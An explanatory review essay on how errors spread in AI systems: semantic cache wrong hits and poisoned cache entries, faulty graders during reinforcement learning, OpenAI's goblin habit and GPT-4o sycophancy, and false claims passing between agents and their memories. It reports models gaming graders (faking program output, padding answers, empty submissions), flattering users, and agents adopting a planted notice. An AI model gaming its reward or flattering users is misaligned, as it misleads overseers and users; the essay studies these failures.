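A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. Suppose a customer asks the marketplace's help assistant, "How long do I have to return a phone?", and it answers, "30 days". The cache saves the question, the answer and the question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When another customer asks about "the time limit for sending a phone back", the cache compares the two questions' embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

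If the similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the cache returns "30 days" without calling the model. This is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the model writes a new answer, which the cache can store. Suppose a third customer asks, "How long do I have to return a refurbished phone?", and the limit for refurbished phones is 14 days. If the cache returns "30 days", this is a wrong hit, because the reused answer is wrong for the new question.

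In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call a hit valid only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question. Similarity between the questions can't establish this, because it doesn't take the answer into account. In their example, two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, so the questions match perfectly, but the stored answer is the Matterhorn, which is wrong.

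Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The question about refurbished phones may well be closer to the original than the one about "sending a phone back", because it repeats most of the words. Any threshold low enough to accept the good match would then accept the bad one too. A better way of comparing embeddings can help only up to a point, because an embedding compresses the text. If it has lost the difference that "refurbished" makes, no method that uses only embeddings can recover it.

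Zhang and colleagues measured how often cache hits were invalid for real prompts, using one embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid if the benchmark had put both prompts in the same group. Hits were invalid 84.2% of the time for prompts from a chatbot comparison site, 85.8% for web searches and 46.7% for classification tasks. Another embedding model or threshold would give different figures, so these are not typical error rates for caches in use. They do show that most hits can be invalid even at a threshold that sounds strict.

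### Keeping wrong hits within a budget

An error budget is the largest share of queries for which the operator lets the cache return a wrong answer. With a budget of 1%, a cache that handles 10,000 queries can return up to 100 wrong answers. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested several ways of staying within such a budget.

Fixed thresholds did badly, and one exceeded the error budget by a factor of ten. Another method set its threshold using the first tenth of the queries, and its errors reached 18 times the budget when the topics later changed. An earlier system, vCache, was much safer because it learns a separate rule for each stored answer. But it needs at least four checked examples before it will reuse an answer, so it sent the model many questions it could have answered from its stored answers. On three sets of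 queries, it used only 12–55% of its error budget.

Cui and colleagues' system, Surplus, pools evidence from different wordings of the same question. It sorts new queries into 48 levels of risk and answers from the cache only up to the level where the estimated errors stay within the budget.

A cache hit normally produces no evidence about whether the reused answer was right. As with the marketplace that hides the phone seller's listings, evidence comes only from the cases the cache doesn't decide. Surplus therefore sends a random share of its would-be hits to the model anyway. If that share were 5%, each wrong answer found this way would represent an estimated 19 (0.95 / 0.05) that the cache had served. Cui and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average even when the mix of queries changes. Surplus also keeps a running total of estimated errors and reuses answers less readily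 when the total exceeds the budget.

In tests on five sets of queries with error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, Surplus stayed within the budget in all 15 combinations, and its error rate never exceeded 84% of the budget. Every alternative exceeded the budget in at least one combination, though vCache did so in only one. When the queries came in random order, Surplus also got 40% more hits than vCache. In a separate test under heavy load, Surplus cut the average wait by 32%, compared with 24% for vCache.

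A small error budget can still allow a high error rate among reused answers, because the budget is a share of all queries, not just those answered from the cache. On web searches with a 1% budget, Surplus answered 6.9% of queries from the cache, so about one in seven of those answers could have been wrong without exceeding the budget.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as wrong. For chat prompts and web searches, a reused answer passed if the benchmark put the old and new questions in the same group, even if the answer was false when the cache first stored it. In live use, the system would compare the stored answer with a new one from the model, which might repeat its systematic errors. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a budget is only as strict as the feedback behind it, and report that human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark on web searches.

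### Filtering out bad entries

Outsiders can also plant false answers in a cache so that other users receive them. Zhang and colleagues built a filter against this that tries deleting parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest is closer to the new question. If it is, and the deleted words seem to have influenced the stored answer, the filter rejects that answer and the model generates a new one.

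The same check can catch some innocent mistakes. Suppose the cache holds an answer about returning "a phone that I bought refurbished", and the next customer asks about returning a phone. Deleting "that I bought refurbished" from the stored question brings the two questions closer together, and if the stored answer mentions refurbished phones, the filter will probably reject it. But if only the new question contains the extra detail, there is nothing to delete from the stored question, so the check misses the mistake.

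In tests on three types of planted entry, the filter blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of the entries, with a target of rejecting no more than 5% of valid hits. It added about 0.02 milliseconds per hit. The strongest alternative, asking a language model to judge every hit, took 4.4 seconds per hit and blocked only 69.5% of the type it handled worst.

The filter is much less useful against accidental wrong hits. On the real prompts, it rejected 30.6% of all hits for the chatbot site, 3.5% for web searches and 7.4% for classification. Excluding the valid hits it rejected, it caught roughly 35%, 3% and 9% of the invalid ones. Its design also assumes that the model answers an honest question correctly. If an ordinary user asked about the Alps and the model itself came up with the Matterhorn, the stored question would contain nothing suspicious, and the filter would let the answer through.

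## How does an error in a reward model or automatic grader spread?

A stored verdict has no effect until a matching item appears. A grader used to train an AI model also influences which answers appear, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the grader scores highly.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model then answers new questions, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of steps. The grader may be a reward model, or a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests.

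A popular method called GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question. If r_i is the score of answer *i*, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes answers like the first more common. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

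Suppose the marketplace trains its help assistant with a grader that overrates answers containing the word "guaranteed". At first, 1% of answers contain it. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the word by 1.5, it will appear in 37% of answers after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. If the marketplace had only used the grader to rate a fixed set of answers, the grader would have overrated only the 1% that contain the word. The trained assistant will also keep using the word after training ends, in answers that no grader has scored.

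### Random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at a rate *a* and fails right answers at a rate *b*, and its mistakes are otherwise random. A pass is worth one point. Right answers then earn 1 − b points on average and wrong ones earn a, so the lead of right answers over wrong ones is

J = 1 − a − b.

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), right answers average 0.8 points and wrong ones average 0.1. The lead for right answers, J, is therefore 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect grader. Training with the faulty grader gets 70% of the signal, which still favors right answers.

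Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed an idealized version of GRPO with such a grader. As long as J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, however noisy the grader is. At J = 0 the share doesn't change systematically, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The same turning point appeared when they trained a small model to write Python programs. The analysis assumes that the model sometimes gets the answer right before training, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

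The slowdown depends on how often the model is right, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which includes the grader's noise. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the grader in the example gives about 70% of the clean signal when half the model's answers are right, but about 47% when nine in ten are right.

Experiments have found that training tolerates random grading errors fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on coding tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. Each score is the peak of a single run, so it may overstate the model's performance. *Checking the Checkers*, the synthesis of work on faulty graders, describes a model that rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math test even though the grader's verdicts were reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct verdicts, it reached 75.9%.

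But a different model in the same study collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slow learning. Slow learning can also lead to a worse final model, because developers stop training when the budget runs out. Random errors with the same J can also have different effects. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongly failed answers and 14.6 when most were wrongly passed ones. With a perfect grader, the model scored 20.8.

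A model's test score can improve even when J = 0, so an improvement does not show that the grader was any good. One math model gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training on random scores, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions.

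### Errors that the model can trigger

Suppose the marketplace's grader passes every answer that contains "guaranteed" and makes no other mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that contain the word. When that share is 1%, J is 0.99, so the grader looks much better than the random one above. But a wrong answer with the word gets the same reward as a right answer, and training reinforces both. By the time 97% of wrong answers contain the word, the grader passes almost every answer, right or wrong, and J has fallen to 0.03.

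*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested errors of this kind on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can always check the true answer. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. Both models started at about 20% correct. Each run used a grader with one deliberate fault. The researchers then tested the trained models on 500 new questions, with these results:

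| Fault in the grader | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

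When a grader wrongly failed answers in a common format, it did little lasting damage, because the models learned to use another format. Even a grader that failed every English answer only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

Wrongly passing answers was worse, and the result depended on what else the models wrote when they used the trigger word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began with the word and mostly added correctly, but training stalled because nearly every answer passed. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. The grader rewarded this, so the models unlearned how to add.

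To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, the researchers repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that were common and appeared mostly in bad answers led to collapse. One was "reason step by", which comes from the instructions and was in 12.8% of answers before training. The model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" also appeared mostly in bad answers, but in only 5.9% of answers overall. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

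The grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well the models will do. When the researchers narrowed the range of accepted answers to those on one side of the true value, the grader passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models did worse. An error also has to be rewarded reliably to spread. When "python" wrongly passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to normal. This may be partly because correct arithmetic always passes, so it eventually gets more reward than a trick that works half the time.

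Using a perfect grader on every tenth step rescued most of the stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These were simple tasks with planted faults, but *Checking the Checkers* found similar results with real graders. One language model used as a grader tended to pass answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. After another model was trained against this grader, 94% of that model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With a different language model as the grader, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the trained model learned to submit empty answers.

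Some real errors are harder to exploit. An incomplete set of coding tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but changed results on separate tests by only 0.2, and the share of wrongly passed programs did not grow over 800 steps. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from its 58 studies that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. But the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

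### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured this divergence in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The scores the smaller models gave kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

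One of their methods was simply to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. If d measures how far this moves the answers from the original model's (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results.

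Random noise alone doesn't easily explain the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues showed that if the smaller model's score were the true score plus well-behaved, independent noise, selecting for it would still raise the true score, though by less than the smaller model's score rose. Either the noise was less well behaved than that, or something other than noise was involved. But their "true" score also came from a model, so the experiment can't show how far either score departed from what people wanted.

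*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action, and a model has to name the features that mattered to the decision, such as the user's role or the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can check every feature.

One faulty grader checked whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but it did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it named eight features when three would have been enough. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

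Before training, the researchers had also tested each grader on pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew. This grader preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. A grader with 30% random noise did so 30.8% of the time, but noise only diluted the training signal. In the original runs, overgenerous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as overly strict ones with the same rate of wrong preferences. The direction of the damage was the same in all ten repeat runs and statistically clear in seven, but its size varied. The results are more hopeful than those of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* because a test before training and a short trial run together predicted which kind of failure would follow. So far, this has worked for small models on one type of task.

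Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain how a grader's score can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a grader passes 60% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are right. Training might raise the pass rate to 80% but also raise the share of passed answers that are wrong to 40%. The score would then be a third higher, but only 48% of all answers would be right.

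In an idealized model, training can make wrongly passed answers increasingly common, because they contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of all passed answers. They don't always keep growing, since whatever makes right answers more common may also make these errors rarer.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no one can detect these errors from the training record alone. The record contains the questions, the answers and the grader's scores, and it would look the same if every passed answer were right. Finding the errors takes outside evidence about which answers are correct.

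### The goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until it became much larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to a reward.

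The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. Its instructions asked for playful language, which accounted for some of the difference.

OpenAI compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, that figure would be about half. OpenAI had meant to reward a playful style, but had unknowingly given especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

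The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions increased in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. Some of the model's answers also became training examples for later models. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

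OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Because the model had already learned the habit, which persisted without the faulty reward, OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the creature mentions.

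OpenAI measured how concentrated the habit was in the Nerdy personality, found that the reward scored creature answers higher, and measured a parallel rise in other answers. It did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. The spread from Nerdy training to other answers is an inference, which OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests". Something else, such as another reward or shared training examples, could have raised both rates together. The clearest test would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI does not report doing so. Finding goblins in GPT-5.5's training examples also does not show how much of its habit came from them.

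*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether such a habit can spread. Two small models were trained on examples that mentioned goblins, always with the same instructions at the start, and then tested with other instructions. When the training instructions were "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with those instructions and 39% with others. When the training instructions gave the model a "playful mentor" personality, which sounds much closer to Nerdy, the habit mostly did not spread, and the rate was 62 percentage points higher with those instructions than with others.

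This changed when a model had already learned to mention goblins without any special instructions. Training it under a particular personality then spread the habit almost everywhere, and the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This fits OpenAI's idea that reused answers helped the goblin mentions spread, but the evidence is indirect because these models learned by copying examples, not from a reward.

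Zhao and colleagues also largely prevented the spread by penalizing changes in how the model behaved without special instructions. Mentions of the word under other instructions fell from 39% to 4.5%, and the model still used the word when it had the training instructions.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

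In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

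The evidence for this is weaker than for the goblins. Restoring the old version removed the behavior, so the update was clearly responsible, but it contained several changes. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the new reward's scores for flattering and frank answers, or results from retraining the model without that reward. It called its explanation an "early assessment".

The evidence is better on why OpenAI missed the problem. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too, so the two were likely to share an error. The only warning came from expert testers who thought the model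 felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Later research has clarified the general mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that it was often unclear whether to blame the reward, the training method or both. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes its analysis, raters' preference for agreement can enter the reward model. Training then makes the model agree more if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the user tend to score higher. OpenAI's goblin audit checked for much the same pattern with a different feature. A similar audit of the thumbs-up reward would have directly tested its role in the GPT-4o update.

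Even so, a reward need not be the original source of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved versions of 30 open models from different stages of training. The test gave each model a moral question, an answer it had supposedly already given, and a reply from a user who disagreed. Most of the model families already gave in to users before the later stages of training, when developers use preferences and rewards. Those stages made giving in more likely in some cases and less likely in others. The study didn't include OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show what happened to GPT-4o, but it does show that sycophancy in a trained model is not enough evidence that the reward caused it.

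## How does a mistaken conclusion spread through AI agents and their memory?

A faulty grader changes an AI model during training, but an agent can also pick up a mistake after training by reading it. Language models write each output from their context, the text they are given at that moment, which may include instructions, documents, messages from other agents and notes on earlier work. If nothing in that text marks a statement as doubtful, an agent may treat it as settled and build on it.

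In the phone seller's case, one agent wrote in a note that four shops belonged to the same person. That note led a second agent to freeze three of the shops and a third agent to delete their reviews, though neither agent repeated the statement.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines adoption of a false claim in a way that covers such cases. An agent adopts the claim if its output entails it, for example by mentioning "the owner of these four shops". An agent also adopts the claim by relying on it implicitly, which means that its conclusion or action would no longer hold if the claim were negated or removed from the agent's context. The freeze and the deletions are both implicit reliance. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

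Xie and colleagues say a group of agents has reached a false consensus when the probability that an agent has adopted a false claim, averaged over all the agents, stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. The agents don't need to vote on the claim or discuss it. With a threshold of 70%, four agents would be in false consensus if three of them kept acting on the same false claim.

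### How the shape of the network matters

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a claim like an infection. Suppose an agent reads messages from *k* agents that have adopted the claim, and each message has a chance β of passing it on. The agent then adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k.

If β is 0.3, an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the claim after one such message and a 66% chance after three. Agents that have adopted the claim drop it at a rate δ.

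According to the model, a claim that starts with a few agents will spread to more agents if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly messages feed back into the group. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. In a one-way chain, nothing comes back to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the test predicts no spread. But a chain can still pass an error all the way down. When the researchers planted a meaningless codeword in a chain of five agents, it ended up in 92% of the agents' outputs. They describe the test as a heuristic, but it is not reliable even as a rough guide for chains.

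Their main experiment used six popular frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent adopted it, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In groups with a hub, it jumped to the workers once the hub adopted it, and in group chats it reached everyone within about three steps.

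In the two frameworks with a hub, all the agents adopted the notice when it started at the hub. When it started with a worker, the adoption rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because a worker's message reaches the rest of the group only if the hub passes it on.

These rates are probably much higher than they would be for an ordinary mistake, because the notice was part of an agent's own instructions, which models learn to follow, and the agents had little reason to doubt it. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message. The claim rarely reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did 46.7% of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy, it usually reached the final output.

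Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it directly. They counted how many rounds of work contained the error before a correction arrived, and found 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 when they intervened at step 6. That number would rise with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

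### Why agreement may add no evidence

Suppose the first agent linked the four shops because they had all logged in from the same computer. Say this is four times as likely if the shops share an owner as it is if they don't. The evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If the odds of a shared owner were even before, they are now 4 to 1, or 80%.

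Now suppose three agents report the shared owner, but the second and third only read the first one's note. A fourth agent that treats these as three independent reports will calculate odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%. There is only one login record, so the odds should still be 4 to 1. If the marketplace freezes accounts when it is at least 95% sure, it will freeze the shops because of the double counting.

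The strength of an agent's agreement as evidence depends on how likely the agent would have been to agree if the claim were false. Suppose the second agent checks tax records before it agrees, and endorses 95% of true claims like this one and 60% of false ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1. An agent that repeats whatever it reads has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its agreement doesn't change the odds. Checks also add less evidence when the agents run on similar models, because they tend to make the same errors.

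### Information cascades

Copying can also mislead people who reason correctly about what others know. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In this model, people choose one after another between two options, A and B, one of which is better for everyone. Each person has a private signal about which option is better and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them.

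Suppose each signal is right two times in three. The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he chooses the same option. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he follows his own signal.

Suppose both choose A. The third person can infer that both had signals for A. Even if her own signal favors B, the evidence is two to one for A, so she chooses A too. Her choice would have been the same with either signal, so the fourth person can't infer her signal from it. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him, a pattern called an information cascade.

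The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

On average, the cascade begins after 3.6 choices, and later choices add no information, however large the crowd gets. The crowd's choice is about as reliable as a majority vote among five people who each follow their own signal, which would be wrong 21% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 1,000.

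An observer who saw ten people in a row choose A might treat the choices as ten independent signals and calculate odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because only the first two choices carried any information. Courts that follow one another's rulings can also make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

Real cascades are less stable than this. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had volunteers choose one after another, in sequences of 20 or 40. Cascades often collapsed soon after they formed, and then formed again. When a cascade switched sides, it more often went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. People sometimes break from the crowd, more often when their own signal disagrees with it, and their choices give the people after them new information.

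AI agents may not have this advantage. An agent that only reads a case file has no private signal, so it can't break a cascade by trusting its own evidence. Passing on evidence as well as conclusions would help. In the model, a crowd that could see everyone's signals would almost always find the right answer eventually.

### When errors shrink along a chain

In one recent experiment, errors became less common as answers passed from agent to agent. For *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split each answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, using reference facts and another model's judgment. In the three-agent chains, the average score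 fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

Part of this fall seems to come from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's overall average matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for third agents. So GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always third, which would mean the comparison is between models as well as positions.

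A further test that varied the order of the models gives a better estimate. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it went last, and about 0.418 when it went first. Seeing other answers therefore seemed to help, but by about 0.09 rather than the full 0.15.

Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 35% were corrected and 19% became less wrong, while 21% remained errors and 7% got worse. Most of the rest disappeared or were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. Some of the improvement probably came from agents saying less, which can lower their scores for unsupported content.

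### When a flawed step makes the next one worse

Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCoReviewBench* that errors carried over between steps when they used language models to sort comments from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. In one step, the models put each comment into categories, such as writing or experiments. In a later step, they decided who was right when a paper's authors disputed a comment. Human annotators then checked the results for 50 papers.

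Weighted by comment length, the later decision was wrong 31.41% of the time when the categories were right and 47.45% of the time when they were wrong. But only 11% of the text had the wrong categories, so these cases made up 15.73% of the later errors. Even if the wrong categories caused the whole gap, fixing all of them would only reduce the later error rate from 33.2% to 31.4%.

The true effect is probably even smaller. Deng and colleagues point out that some papers are harder to judge, and a confusing discussion can cause mistakes at both steps. The later decisions were entirely right for 48% of the papers and entirely wrong for 18%, which suggests that much of the error came from a few difficult papers.

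### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues compared error levels at the start and end of a chain, while Deng and colleagues compared what happened after good and bad inputs. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability *a* after a correct input and *b* after a wrong one. If the error rate before the step is *e*, the rate after it is

a(1 − e) + b·e.

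If an agent makes an error 10% of the time when its input is right (*a*) and 50% of the time when its input is wrong (*b*), a wrong input makes an error five times as likely. If 40% of the first agent's outputs are wrong, the error rate falls to 26% at the second agent and 20% at the third. If only 5% are wrong at first, the rate rises to 12% and then 15%. Both rates approach about 17%. Errors can therefore carry over at every step and still become rarer along the chain, provided the first agent's error rate is above that level.

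The error rate at which a chain settles depends largely on whether later agents can recover from a bad input. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent answered the same question about photosynthesis, a well-known topic, so a later agent could draw on what it already knew. In *CoCoReviewBench*, the later step had a different job and did not redo the sorting. The agents that received the outdated notice had even less chance of recovering, because general knowledge doesn't include which data source a company uses. If nobody can spot the error, *b* is close to 100% and the error rate can only go up.

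Some errors are hard to catch even though every later step works properly. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three systems that automate meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They found that confusion about which result was meant could carry through to the statistics and the final report. For example, a system might need patients' blood pressure after six months but take the figure for twelve. The number is in the study and the arithmetic is correct, so checking either would not reveal the mistake.

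### Mistakes in an agent's memory

Errors can also spread from one job to the next, because many agents keep a memory of past jobs. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar old ones and shows the agent how it handled them. The system may then store the agent's new output in memory too. If an old record contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it in the new one, and later tasks may then retrieve either record.

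Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with agents for three jobs: answering questions about medical records, planning a car's path and identifying attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and then worked through more than a thousand tasks. The researchers varied which of its own results it could store:

| Results added to memory | Medical records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
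| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents performed worse when they stored everything in memory than when they stored nothing, especially at driving. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more the agents tended to imitate the old output. This helps when the old output was right but does harm when it was wrong.

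To check whether the errors were to blame, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test, with the agent retrieving the same past tasks but seeing the correct answers instead of its own. The agent did better from the start, and this advantage grew over time if it had been storing everything or whatever the language model approved. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct answers.

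They also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. When results were judged against known answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same model scores every record in the memory, so its scoring errors can both let bad records in and remove good ones.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to copy a bad example. The best results also depended on having the right answers, which an agent in real use seldom has.

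### Errors rewritten as lessons

Some agents store general lessons as well as records of what they did. Suppose the marketplace's agent writes the rule "shops that use the same freight forwarder have the same owner". It follows the rule, freezes some shops and records the case as closed. Later, the agent reviews its records for useful lessons and writes the rule again in different words. If someone then deletes the original rule, the new version remains, along with the records from which the agent could write another.

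Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose that agents keep records of their past work but write lessons only for the task at hand and then discard them. To test this, they compared agents that kept their lessons with agents that discarded them, over ten rounds of practice. The tasks were household chores in a text-based world and purchases from a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates on new tasks, along with those of a standard agent that has no memory:

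| Model and task | Lessons kept, % | Lessons discarded, % | No memory, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 26.7 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 34.0 | 46.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 92.7 | 96.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3 | 54.0 | 36.0 |

Discarding lessons was better than keeping them in every case. A Llama agent that kept its lessons did about as well as one with no memory. Qwen still gained a lot from memory when it kept its lessons, and discarding them added only a few points. This may be because Qwen, the stronger model, wrote better lessons or was better at ignoring bad ones.

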